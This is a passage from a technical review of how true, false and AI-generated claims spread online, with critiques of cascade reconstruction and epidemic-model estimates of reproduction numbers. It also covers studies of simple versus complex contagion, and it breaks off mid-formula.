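The best-known application of these measures, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), predates generative AI. It analysed about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories and agreed on 95 to 98 per cent of them. False stories spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. No true cascade went beyond ten steps from its seed, but some false ones went past 19. Users were 70 per cent more likely to repost a false story than a true one, after controls for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verification.

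Fact-checkers may choose unusual rumours, so the researchers had three students check a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False stories again spread more. The gap in structural virality was about half the gaps in size, depth and breadth (0.066 against 0.131 to 0.139 on a measure of how far two distributions differ).

Vosoughi and colleagues also counted each story's separate cascades, meaning the number of people who posted it without reposting someone else. True stories had over 1,000 cascades more often than false ones did. We would expect this if many people read the same news report and each posted it. A false story that a chatbot gives to many users could show the same pattern.

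DeVerna and colleagues used the same data to test how much the choice of parents matters. Their sample was 40,839 cascades with at least one repost and complete follower counts. Of these, 28,062 had three or more postings and so left some choice of parent. They rebuilt each cascade 100 times under each of nine settings of γ and α, and compared the trees with one another and with the originals from Vosoughi and colleagues. For cascades of more than about 100 postings, two reconstructions typically shared fewer than a fifth of their links. Even reconstructions made under the same setting differed in who had copied whom.

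Two trees can have different links but the same shape, so the researchers also compared the distributions of depth, maximum breadth and structural virality. They found significant differences in 122 of 135 comparisons. Lower values of γ, which favour recent posts over large accounts, produced deeper, narrower and more structurally viral cascades. With tens of thousands of cascades, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the count doesn't measure the size of the distortion. Nor can we tell from these comparisons which reconstruction is best, because nobody has the true trees. DeVerna and colleagues don't present their own method as more accurate.

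The shape comparison pools true and false stories, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them would remain under a different rule for assigning parents. Errors that affect both groups equally might cancel. But the people who spread false stories had fewer followers, and a rule that favours large accounts would probably make true stories look more like broadcasts for that reason alone. Cascade size is more reliable because X supplies it without any guess about parents.

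The star that the platform supplies is a poor substitute for any of these reconstructions. In a separate test on 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week of the 2022 US midterm elections, DeVerna and colleagues ranked users by how many reposts they had caused. The ranking from the star correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the rankings from rebuilt trees. Part of this disagreement is inevitable because a star gives intermediate reposters no credit. A modeller who looked for influential spreaders of the barge story in the raw data would therefore find only the people who posted it first.

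### Comparing cascades of the same size

Large cascades tend to be deeper than small ones, whatever they are about. If people are simply more willing to repost false stories, false cascades will be larger on average and therefore deeper, even if they spread in the same way as true ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) removed this effect by comparing only cascades of equal size. The structural differences between true and false news disappeared, but those between images, videos, news and petitions persisted, so matching doesn't remove every real difference in shape.

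If false stories form the same trees as true ones of equal size, a model can use one mechanism for both and give false stories a higher average infectiousness. Juul and Ugander add a theoretical analysis and suggest that reducing infectiousness may be enough to limit false news. If the shapes still differed after matching for size, the model would need something else, such as a different network or different sharing rules. Matching doesn't correct errors in reconstructing the trees, and a reconstruction rule that treats true and false stories differently could create or hide a difference in shape even at equal size.

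### AI-generated images on Reddit

There is little evidence on the shape of cascades of AI-generated content. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, studied 5,660 posts from five Reddit forums, including r/conspiracy, r/politics and r/deepfakes. They grouped the posts into 1,804 cascades, mainly by identical image addresses and by Reddit's crosspost links, which connect a post to the one it came from. One classifier identified post titles that were misinformation and agreed with human reviewers on about 80 per cent of 100 titles. Another identified AI-generated images and was right on 91 per cent of 109 test images.

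| Classifier's flags | Mean size | Mean depth | Mean structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| AI-generated only | 5.13 | 4.13 | 0.74 |
| Misinformation only | 2.58 | 1.58 | 0.56 |
| Both | 26.96 | 25.96 | 7.14 |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that AI-generated misinformation spreads faster and further, but much of the depth of their cascades comes from how they reconstructed them. They attached any post without a crosspost link to the post immediately before it in time, so ten people who each found the same image elsewhere and posted it independently would form a chain ten posts long. For misinformation without an AI flag, the first repost came 2,370 hours later on average, which is more than three months. After a gap that long, it is hard to believe that the earlier post usually caused the later one.

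Depth equals size minus one in every row, so the depth column adds no information to the size column. A pure chain has that depth, but pure chains with a mean size of 26.96 would have a mean structural virality of at least 8.6, and the table's value is 7.14. The branching figures also show that some posts had more than one repost attached, which can't happen in a chain. The depth and structural virality figures therefore can't both be correct under the paper's definitions.

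The group with both flags, which averages 27 posts, can contain at most about 60 of the 1,804 cascades, because the overall average is only 3.14 posts and no group averages fewer than 2.32. With so few cascades, a few popular images could account for the group's higher average. If one flagged title was enough to classify a cascade, long cascades would also have had more chances to enter the group by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags one title in ten would flag at least one title in 19 per cent of two-post cascades and in 94 per cent of 27-post cascades.

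Chauhan and colleagues also trained models to predict which cascades become structurally viral. The best had an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen viral cascade above a randomly chosen non-viral one 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest predictors were the numbers of flagged posts in each cascade. A cascade with 20 flagged posts must contain at least 20 posts, and the reconstruction rule makes cascades with more posts longer, so the model's inputs probably revealed the outcome. A fair test would use only what an observer could know when the first post appears, or within a fixed time afterwards.

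### Harmful messages on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has no public record of who forwarded a message from whom, and encryption prevents the company from reading the messages. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2026) uses 5.16 million messages from 5,953 groups, which 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated between October 2023 and June 2024. The study isn't about AI-generated content and doesn't label which messages came from AI systems, but it shows how much researchers can recover when they see only a small part of each cascade.

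The researchers knew when a message reached each group, so they inferred the paths between groups by assuming that transmission is more likely when the delay is short. Their algorithm also allows for messages that enter from outside the observed groups. A model of claims that start with chatbots would also need to do this. They then assumed that they had sampled about 2 per cent of all groups and looked for the complete tree most likely to produce such a sample. They describe that tree by its breadth, which is the average number of groups to which each group passes the message, and its depth, which is the number of layers.

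A professional fact-checker labelled messages that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". The 401 misinformation messages had an estimated breadth of 3.68 and depth of 4.86, against 3.47 and 4.77 for 1,149 ordinary messages that had also spread widely. These small differences multiply at every layer, so a tree with the misinformation values contains roughly 770 groups and one with the ordinary values about 530.

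The depth estimates call for caution because the method was less accurate on shallower simulated cascades. Its estimates were within about 3 per cent for cascades about ten layers deep, but 17 to 25 per cent too high for those about six layers deep. The real messages appear to have spread through fewer than five layers, and the gap in depth between misinformation and ordinary viral messages is only 2 per cent. The method may overestimate both groups by similar amounts, and Liu and colleagues found the same ordering when they assumed sampling rates from 1 to 5 per cent. But they didn't match cascades by size, so size could explain the difference in depth, as Juul and Ugander found on Twitter. Misinformation could be spreading by the same process as other viral messages but reaching more groups.

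### The study that is missing

No study appears to compare the shapes of AI-generated and human-made cascades of the same size. Such a study could start from posts that researchers label before they know how far each one spread, which avoids the selection by Community Notes. It could also compare posts by the same author, as Wu and colleagues did on LinkedIn. For reposts, this would hold the author's followers roughly constant, which matters because Goel and colleagues found that the size of the largest broadcast mostly determines a cascade's popularity. The posts should also be of the same kind, for example false claims about the same topic in the same month, with text and images analysed separately.

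Such a study would need a very large sample. If AI-generated posts reach 100 postings as rarely as the links on Twitter did, collecting 1,000 such cascades would require about 4 million AI-generated seeds. Lowering the minimum to 20 postings would reduce the number of seeds needed and still allow cascades to differ in shape, since a star of that size scores 1.9 and a chain scores 7. Researchers could also report each claim's number of independent seeds as a separate result.

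The researchers would then rebuild every cascade under several rules for choosing parents and compare AI-generated with human-made cascades of equal size under each rule. A difference that appears only when γ is low would be an artifact of the method. To justify modelling AI-generated claims with their own spreading mechanism, the researchers would need a difference that holds under every setting and when checked against a platform's own click records. Until someone finds one, the simpler assumption is that AI-generated claims spread through the same kinds of trees as other claims and differ only in how many seeds they have and how many people each posting reaches.

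## Fitting an epidemic model and estimating the reproduction number

If AI-generated claims differ from other claims mainly in how many seeds they have and how many people see each post, a model of their spread has to separate those two quantities from people's willingness to repost. The standard epidemic equations don't separate them. They start with a few infectious people, and every later case comes from an earlier one.

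### What the compartments mean for a claim

The SIR model describes how users move between three groups:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dD/dt = γI

S is the number of susceptible users, I the number of infectious users and D the number who have recovered (the usual letter, R, would clash with the reproduction number). N is the total. β is the number of new postings per day that one infectious user causes while everyone else is susceptible. γ is the proportion of infectious users who stop causing new postings each day, so a user stays infectious for 1/γ days on average. A user infected early on causes β postings a day for 1/γ days, which gives R0 = β/γ.

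In a study of how Feynman diagrams spread among physicists, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, added a group of exposed people and a group of sceptics. Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*, adapted this SEIZ model to tweets:

dS/dt = −βSI/N − bSZ/N

dE/dt = (1 − p)βSI/N + (1 − l)bSZ/N − ρEI/N − εE

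dI/dt = pβSI/N + ρEI/N + εE

dZ/dt = lbSZ/N

A susceptible user who meets a poster posts at once with probability p and otherwise becomes exposed. A susceptible user who meets a sceptic becomes a sceptic with probability l and otherwise becomes exposed. Exposed users post later, after meeting a poster (at rate ρ) or on their own (at rate ε).

| Group | For the barge story | What a researcher can observe |
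|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (S) | Users who haven't met the story and might post it | Nothing |
| Exposed (E) | Users who have seen it and will post it later | Nothing until they post |
| Infectious (I) | Users whose posting still causes new ones | That they posted, but not whether the posting still has any effect |
| Sceptical (Z) | Users who have seen it and don't post it, whatever they believe | Nothing |
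| Recovered (D) | Users whose posting no longer causes new ones | That they posted, but not when its effect ended |

The size of the susceptible group is especially uncertain. Jin and colleagues note that Twitter had about 175 million registered accounts, but about 90 million had no followers and 56 million followed nobody. They therefore fitted the total population and the starting size of every group, along with the rates.

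The Twitter version of SEIZ also gives no usable reproduction number. In the original equations, people leave the population at a rate μ, and R0 = β(ε + pμ)/(μ(ε + μ)). Jin and colleagues dropped μ because a topic on Twitter lasts only days. Without μ, nobody stops being infectious, and R0 grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

### Following single postings

The independent cascade model is a simple contagion on a network that tracks individual users instead of group totals. Each user who posts a claim has one chance to get each follower to post it too, with a fixed probability C of success. If users have 200 followers on average and C is 0.2 per cent, each post leads to about 0.4 more. The actual number is usually higher, because people who follow many accounts see more posts and also tend to have more followers.

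A branching process leaves out the network. Each posting causes a random number of direct reposts, drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean R. Let T be the expected size of a cascade. The seed counts as one posting, and each of its R direct reposts starts a smaller cascade that also has expected size T. So T = 1 + RT, which gives

T = 1/(1 − R)

for R below 1. At R = 0.95 the average cascade has 20 postings. If R is 1 or more, the expected size is infinite, and the formula fails because a real platform runs out of people.

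Seeds may come from unusually large accounts. If a seed causes Q direct reposts on average and every later posting causes R, the expected cascade size is 1 + Q/(1 − R). A broadcaster with Q = 50 would start cascades with an average of 101 postings, even if R among everyone else were only 0.5.

### How extra seeds pass for contagion

Seeds multiplied by 1/(1 − R) gives the expected total number of postings, so very different processes can produce the same total.

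| Seeds | R | Average cascade size | Total postings | New postings in the tenth round of reposting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 20 | 2,000 | 60 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 5 | 2,000 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |

Suppose the barge story used to produce 100 seeds and 200 postings, and now produces 2,000 postings because a chatbot tells it to ten times as many visitors. A modeller who still assumes 100 seeds will conclude that R has risen from 0.5 to 0.95, even though people are no more willing to repost the story.

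Every posting that isn't a seed is a direct repost of some other posting. The number of direct reposts is therefore the total minus the seeds, and dividing by the total gives a simple estimate:

R = 1 − seeds/postings

This holds for finished cascades and doesn't require the repost tree, so doubts about who copied whom matter little for R, provided the researcher has counted the seeds correctly. If a reconstruction wrongly attaches 500 of the 1,000 seeds to other people's cascades, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

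A steady rise in seeds can look like an epidemic. Suppose each posting causes 0.5 reposts the next day and the number of seeds grows by 10 per cent a day. Total postings will soon grow by 10 per cent a day too. A modeller who assumes there were no seeds after the first day would estimate R at 1.1, but the true R is 0.5, and postings would halve every day if the chatbot stopped generating the story.

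Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, keep the two sources of growth apart. They track e, the average distance between people's beliefs and the truth, and q, the error in what AI systems produce. If everyone relies on AI to the same degree, their equation reduces to

next e = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)αe + (1 − δ)μq

where μ is now the share of people's information that comes from AI, δ is the share of error that checking or forgetting removes, and α is the amplification as people pass things on. If q stays constant and (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α is below 1, e settles at (1 − δ)μq divided by 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α. This is the seeds formula again, with AI error as the seeds and the multiplier on e as R. Heavier use of AI raises the first and lowers the second, because people get less of their information from one another.

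The equation is an approximation for small errors. Bos and Bosi derive their results from theory and do not fit them to data. They also let q depend on what circulates, and Wang models this feedback too.

### Estimates from Twitter cascades

In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2021) tested the branching process on 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010. They rebuilt the trees using Goel and colleagues' parent rule, and kept only cascades that began in the first half of the collection period, so that each had time to finish. They divided the number of postings in each generation by the number in the generation before.

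The ratio stayed roughly constant over the generations with enough data, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. The whole distribution of direct reposts per posting was also almost the same from one generation to the next, which a branching process requires and a constant average alone wouldn't establish. With the fitted distributions, the theory predicted a mean structural virality of 1.44 for the referendum cascades and 1.81 for the links, and the observed values were 1.47 and 1.77.

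Both collections leave out seeds that nobody reposted. This has little effect on an estimate of R from later generations, but it would greatly inflate one from seed counts. If R = 0.5 and reposts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, about 607 of every 1,000 seeds get no reposts. Leaving them out reduces the data to 393 seeds and 1,393 postings, which raises the estimate of R to 0.72.

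The link collection also over-represented large cascades, so 0.90 is probably too high for links in general. The cascades that Goel and colleagues collected on the same platform a year or two later imply an R of only 0.23.

Gleeson and colleagues also compared two explanations of the repost distribution. The independent cascade model, which gives every follower the same chance of reposting, fitted worse than a model of limited attention, in which a user's chance of reposting any one post falls in proportion to the number of accounts they follow. If AI tools fill feeds with more posts, each post may therefore be less likely to be reposted. Gleeson and colleagues did not test this, but if it is true, R for one claim depends on how much else is circulating.

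### Estimates from growth curves in 2020

Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, used totals instead of cascades. They collected 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about COVID-19 from Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Gab between 1 January and 14 February 2020. They treated each author who started posting on the subject as a new infection. According to the preprint, they matched the cumulative number of authors to the infected group (I) plus the recovered group, so they could not observe recovery separately.

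"The COVID-19 social media infodemic" fitted the SIR model and a simpler formula, exponential growth with a damping term. Every estimate of R0 was above 1, which the paper took as a sign of a possible "infodemic". But the estimates depended heavily on the model. The damped formula gave 1.44 to 1.51 on Reddit and 1.65 to 2.06 on Twitter, while the SIR model gave 2.4 to 2.8 on Reddit and 4.0 to 5.1 on Twitter. The two models' ranges don't overlap on any of the five platforms, so the choice of model mattered more than the sampling error that the ranges express.

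The SIR estimate of the reproduction number on Instagram was between 110 and 160. Cinelli and colleagues call this unrealistic and attribute it to a sudden jump in new authors that a smooth epidemic curve can't reproduce.

These values can't be compared directly with 0.46 and 0.90, since they describe a whole topic and not the reposts of single posts. The SIR fit also makes a much stronger assumption here, that each new author was infected by an earlier one. Activity changed on all five platforms around 20 January, the day of the World Health Organization's first situation report on the virus, and many authors must have learnt of COVID-19 from the news instead.

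Cinelli and colleagues also found that posts linking to questionable outlets grew in step with posts linking to reliable ones, and concluded that the two kinds of information spread in the same way. Their evidence is that plotting one running total against the other gives a nearly straight line. But running totals never fall, and both sets of outlets were covering the same event, so the line could easily be nearly straight even if people passed on the two kinds of post quite differently.

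### Why a close fit doesn't identify the mechanism

Early in an SIR epidemic, postings grow at a rate r = β − γ. Since R0 = β/γ, it follows that

R0 = 1 + r/γ

The early growth curve gives the growth rate r, but R0 also depends on how long a posting keeps causing new ones. If postings of the barge story double every day, r is 0.69 per day. R0 is then 1.2 if a posting stays active for six hours, 1.7 if it stays active for a day and 5.9 if it stays active for a week. All three combinations of R0 and active period fit the early curve equally well.

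In the Feynman diagram study by Bettencourt and colleagues, the best-fitting SIR model for Japan has an R0 of 49.6, while the average over their ensemble of fitted parameter sets is 16.9. The early growth rate is nearly the same in both, at about 2 per year. The difference in R0 comes from how long a physicist keeps using the diagrams, which is about 25 years in the best fit and about seven in the average. The data cover only six years, so they can hardly show which duration is right.

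More flexible models fit better but don't necessarily describe the cause more accurately. Jin and colleagues compared SEIZ with SIS, a simpler model that has only susceptible and infectious users, on four news stories and four rumours. The average error was 0.045 for SEIZ and 0.069 for SIS. But SEIZ has ten adjustable numbers (six rates and probabilities, and four starting sizes), while SIS has four. The two models fit equally well on the rumour that the world would end in December 2012.

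The closest fits included the Boston Marathon bombing, with an error of 0.010. In that fit, contact with sceptics moved susceptible users into the exposed group at about 10,000 times the rate that contact with posters did. But sceptics by definition don't tweet, so they can't expose anyone on Twitter. Jin and colleagues reasonably inferred that most people had heard of the bombing from other media. The equations contain no term for other media, so the fitting program compensated by raising the rate of exposure through sceptics. If a chatbot told thousands of users about the barge, a SEIZ fit could wrongly attribute their exposure to sceptics in the same way.

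Maleki and Agarwal's *A Comparative Evaluation of the SIR and SEIZ Epidemiological Models* reports a larger gap, with average errors of 8.6 per cent for SEIZ and 26.25 per cent for SIR on six sets of COVID-19 hashtags from 2020 and 2021. However, the paper gives the SIR infection equation as dS/dt = −λS, without I. If λ is constant, each susceptible user posts at a steady rate regardless of how many others have posted, as they might in response to a broadcast. The symbol λ may be shorthand for βI/N, but if Maleki and Agarwal fitted the equation as written, the comparison doesn't test the SIR model.

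Growth can slow for more than one reason. Some models explain a slowdown with a declining "novelty" factor, which represents people growing tired of a story. Gleeson and colleagues show that a branching process with R below 1 produces the same apparent decline even though each viewer's chance of reposting never changes, because fewer cascades are still spreading.

### Where AI-generated claims break the assumptions

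Fitting these models requires a rule for deciding which postings state the same claim, and AI tools make this harder because they can reword a claim with little effort. Suppose 100 seeds lead to 2,000 postings, and a chatbot rewrote the story in one in five of the 1,900 reposts. If the researcher matches exact text, those 380 reposts count as new seeds and the estimate of R falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Matching by keyword can cause the opposite error by merging independent seeds into one outbreak. Rewording may also change how persuasive the story is, so R may not be constant along the cascade. And a user who has tired of one version may still post another.

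In the independent cascade model, a post reaches only its author's followers, but recommendation feeds such as X's "For You" also show it to strangers. R is then the number of viewers multiplied by the chance that each viewer reposts, and the platform's ranking program largely determines the number of viewers. If the program shows a post to more people once it is doing well, R rises as the cascade grows, and the numbers of reposts that different posts receive are no longer independent. A change to the ranking can also raise R overnight without the claim becoming more convincing. The factor α in Bos and Bosi's model covers both resharing and ranking, so an estimate of α could not separate the two either.

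The SIR equations assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This is badly wrong for a network of followers, but less wrong for a feed that shows people strangers' posts regardless of whom they follow.

The SIR model also treats all susceptible users alike. Rabb, Cowen and colleagues (2021) object in *Cognitive cascades* that this ignores what people already believe. In their simulations, each person has a belief on a seven-point scale and is likely to accept a message only if it is close to that belief. A resident of Lake Orsen who knows that the lake supplies drinking water may never be susceptible to the barge story, while each summer's visitors are. Media institutions start the cascades in these simulations, and a chatbot could fill that role in the same model.

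Recovery has no clear counterpart in the spread of claims. Jin and colleagues rejected the SIR model for Twitter for this reason, and Bettencourt and colleagues point out that the mind has no immune system that clears out ideas. People can drop an idea and take it up again years later. Maleki and Agarwal count a user as recovered after a certain period without using the hashtag, but the length of that period affects γ and therefore R0. An automated account may never recover, since it can post the barge story every morning for years.

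### When the model still works, and signs that it has failed

An epidemic model can still answer a narrow question: how many further postings does each posting cause, on one platform, over a few days? In so short a time the supply of susceptible users hardly changes, and the ranking program probably stays much the same. The modeller should count seeds separately and fit

new postings = new seeds + R × recent postings

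with the recent postings weighted by how quickly reposts usually follow. Epidemiologists handle infections that arrive from abroad in the same way. Where the origin of some postings is unclear, the modeller can calculate R twice. If 600 of 2,000 postings are certainly seeds and another 400 might be, R lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

Repost trees, if available, provide the best check on whether a single R describes the cascade. It doesn't when the distribution of direct reposts per post changes from one generation to the next. A feed that favours popular posts would cause such a change, and so would a claim that becomes more persuasive as people reword it.

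Several peaks in the data are another warning that an SIR model with constant rates may not fit. In that model, infections rise while S/N is above 1/R0 and fall afterwards, and S never increases, so there can be only one peak. *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) mapped about 6,000 linked online communities with some 10 million users and found several peaks in their COVID-19 activity. A later peak can come from new seeds, another platform or sometimes a correction. Jin and colleagues show that tweets about a false report on Fidel Castro's health in October 2012 rose again around the day officials denied it.

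Simultaneous jumps on several platforms suggest a common outside source. A modeller should also distrust an R0 above 100, or one that changes greatly when the fit uses a different recovery time or equation.

Predicting new data is a harder test of the model than fitting existing data. If the chatbot's developer corrects the answer about Lake Orsen, no new seeds arrive, and each round of reposting should be R times the size of the one before. At R = 0.5 the postings would halve each round, and at R = 0.95 they would shrink by only 5 per cent. If the fit gave R = 0.95 but the postings halve each round, the modeller has mistaken seeds for reposts.

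## Testing whether people need several sources before they share

A single reproduction number, R, assumes that each viewer is equally likely to repost a claim, however many people they have seen post it. If people repost the barge story only after seeing it from several sources, R varies across the network. The same post may spread quickly among friends who all know one another but fail among strangers.

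### Two adoption curves

In a simple contagion, the chance of reposting after k exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance after one. Modellers of complex contagion often use a step, with no adoption below a threshold, or an S-shaped curve such as

chance after s sources = l + (h − l)/(1 + e^(−w(s − m)))

Here l and h are the lowest and highest probabilities, m is the number of sources at which the curve climbs fastest, and w is the steepness of the climb. The table uses invented values of p = 10 per cent for the simple curve, and l = 2 per cent, h = 50 per cent, m = 3 and w = 2 for the complex one.

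| Exposures, each from a different source | Simple contagion | Complex contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 44.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 49.1% |

Data from people with exactly three sources could hardly distinguish the two curves. A modeller needs to observe people with one or two sources and people with four or five, and the second group is usually small. Repeated posts by one friend also help to tell the curves apart. Someone who sees the same friend post the barge story three times has a 27.1 per cent chance of reposting it on the simple curve but only 2.9 per cent on the complex one, where three posts from one person count as one source.

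### Long ties and wide bridges

A long tie connects two people who have no contacts in common. Such ties spread diseases and news quickly because they link distant parts of a network. Centola and Macy argue that they can be useless for spreading a complex contagion, which people adopt only after exposure to several sources, because a single long tie provides only one.

They demonstrate this with people arranged in a ring, each tied to the two nearest neighbours on either side. If one source is enough, a single tie across the ring gives the claim a shortcut. If people need two sources, the shortcut takes three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. The first person hears the claim through two of the ties, and the next hears it through the third tie and from the first person. With a threshold of *a* sources, the shortcut takes *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, which is 6 for three sources and 10 for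 four. Random ties rarely form such a shortcut, and rewiring local ties to create them can break the paths along which the claim was already spreading.

The two kinds of contagion therefore call for different interventions. On the simple curve, the first exposure adds most to the chance of reposting, so it helps to limit how many people see the story at all. On the complex curve, it can help more to reduce how many different accounts each person sees it from. In the table, going from four sources to two cuts the chance of reposting from 34.4 to 19.0 per cent on the simple curve, but from 44.3 to 7.7 per cent on the complex one.

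The argument about long ties depends on a strict threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion by giving people a small chance of adopting below the threshold. The S-shaped curve in the table also allows this, with a 2.9 per cent chance per tie, so about three in every 100 long ties would carry the barge story to a distant group, where it could spread locally. Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025), in *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy*, also describe work by Wan, Riedl and Lazer, who found that random networks spread contagions better than clustered ones for most settings of a probabilistic model. Clustering helped only when adoption was very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it.

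Centola told Undark that weak ties are good for spreading information, but that complex behaviour needs more than awareness to spread. On this view, one post could be enough for a visitor to hear about the barge and mention it to others, while cancelling a holiday might take several. Reposting falls somewhere in between, and the number of posts it takes may depend on how embarrassing it would be to be wrong.

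### An experiment with Twitter bots

Observational studies can't easily separate the effect of several sources from people's existing interests, since people with many friends who post about a subject tend to be interested in it themselves. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, addressed part of this problem by creating the sources. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 automated Twitter accounts that posed as people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Whenever a user followed one bot, the other bots tried to get that user to follow them too. By the time of the experiment, the bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots.

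Between 15 November and 2 December 2014, the bots introduced eight hashtags that were new to Twitter. Most promoted something harmless, such as flu vaccination or high-fiving a stranger, but #BanksySF carried a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. Each bot posted two tweets of its own per hashtag, retweeted the first four tweets about it, and then retweeted 15 from outside the botnet.

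The researchers knew which tweets the bots had sent to each user, but not which ones the user had read. They assumed that a user saw each tweet with probability q and repeated the analysis for many values of q. Their simple model counted exposures, and their complex model put the number of distinct sources into an S-shaped curve. The complex model scored better at every value of q on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The gap was small when q was below 0.1 and largest when q was around 0.5.

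This is good evidence against the simple model as Mønsted and colleagues defined it, but weaker evidence for a threshold. Their best simple curve was too low for people with few exposures and too high for people with many, so retweeting rose more slowly with repeated exposure than independent chances would predict. If people need several sources, a simple curve should err in the opposite direction. The observed pattern would make sense if repeated tweets from the same account add little. A third model, in which each new source gives an independent chance and repeats have no effect, might therefore fit well too, but they did not test it. They also grouped the data by exposures to score one model and by sources to score the other, which makes the scores hard to compare.

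The bots controlled what users saw, but users decided how many bots to follow. Someone who follows back eight unfamiliar accounts may retweet more readily than someone who follows back one. Randomly assigning users to one, two or more bots would have removed this difference. The analysis also pools all eight hashtags, so it gives no separate result for the Banksy rumour, the only one that resembles a false claim.

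### Inferring the mechanism from who adopts first

Most researchers can't run an experiment like this and have only a record of who posted and when. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues, 2023) uses the order in which people adopt to tell the two kinds of contagion apart. In a simple contagion, people with many contacts tend to adopt early because they have more people to catch it from. If people instead wait until a certain fraction of their contacts have adopted, having many contacts can delay them. At a threshold of 5 per cent, someone with 20 contacts needs one of them to adopt first, while someone with 200 needs ten.

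The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between a person's place in the order and their number of contacts. On a network of workplace contacts, this correlation alone separated threshold contagions from the others with an AUC of 0.95. To detect group contagion, they then added measures of how many three-person groups each person belonged to. Across nine networks, the full classifier correctly distinguished simple, threshold and group contagion 84 per cent of the time.

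The fractional threshold is a doubtful assumption for rumours. Centola and Macy suggest that the credibility of an urban legend may depend only on how many people have told it, regardless of how many have not. If the threshold is fixed at three people, a user with 200 contacts will probably reach it before a user with 20. Well-connected people would then adopt early in both kinds of contagion, and the correlation would be much less useful.

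Shamsaddini and Rahimian use fixed thresholds and look at loops in the network. If people need two sources, a claim tends to move through triangles of mutual friends, who adopt it at around the same time. A simple contagion can also travel far around a large loop before its two ends meet. They measure how long loops take to fill with adopters, using extended persistent homology, and average the result over the network. Trained on two networks and tested on a third, their classifier was right at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the correlation with the number of contacts. With adoption times for only 40 per cent of people, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. It did worse at thresholds of seven or more, because few people have that many adopting neighbours, so most adoption comes from the small chance of adopting below the threshold.

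Both groups tested their classifiers on contagions they had simulated on real contact networks, so they knew the right answers. Real claims also spread in ways the simulations leave out. Both methods need data on who is connected to whom, or at least how many contacts each person has, and Cencetti and colleagues warn against applying a classifier trained on one network to a very different one. On X, the list of accounts a user follows is a poor guide to what they have seen. Neither classifier has a category for people who got the claim from outside the network. If a chatbot told 1,000 unconnected visitors about the barge, either classifier would still attribute their posts to some kind of contagion between people.

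*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) includes such a category, called spontaneous adoption. It classifies each adoption separately, using only the timelines of the user and the accounts the user follows. This suits claims that some people share at once and others only after hearing them repeatedly. In simulations, its methods were right 82 to 90 per cent of the time when the parameters were known and about 70 per cent when they were unknown.

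They then applied two methods to 6,274 French Twitter users who adopted #GiletsJaunes, the hashtag of the yellow vest protests, in 2018 and 2019.

| Method | Simple | Complex | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood calculation | 4,440 | 1,447 | 387 |
| Random forest (a machine-learning classifier) | 970 | 349 | 4,955 |

The share of spontaneous adoptions is 6 per cent by one method and 79 per cent by the other. Andres and colleagues trace the disagreement to the delay between being persuaded and posting. A user who makes up their mind after one tweet but posts a day later may have seen five more by then. The researchers built a simulation with such delays and retrained the random forest on it. It then classified most adoptions as simple and the fewest as spontaneous. But spontaneous adoptions were very rare in the simulation, which may have made the classifier less likely to choose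 that label. The researchers could not check the results because nobody knows why these users posted.

### How a simple contagion can look complex

Classifiers and fitted curves can also give wrong results because some groups pass on a claim more readily than others. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard, 2023) shows how this happens even when every exposure acts independently.

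Suppose the barge story is circulating in many online groups. In 99 per cent of them, each member who has posted the story passes it to any given other member at some low rate. In the remaining 1 per cent, perhaps forums about wartime secrets, the rate is ten times higher. Within each group the rate per poster never changes, so the contagion is simple everywhere. A researcher who doesn't know which groups are which can only average over groups with the same number of posters. For a claim that is just able to keep spreading and seldom passes between groups, the average rate per poster, as a multiple of the low rate, is

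(b + g^i)/(b + g^(i − 1))

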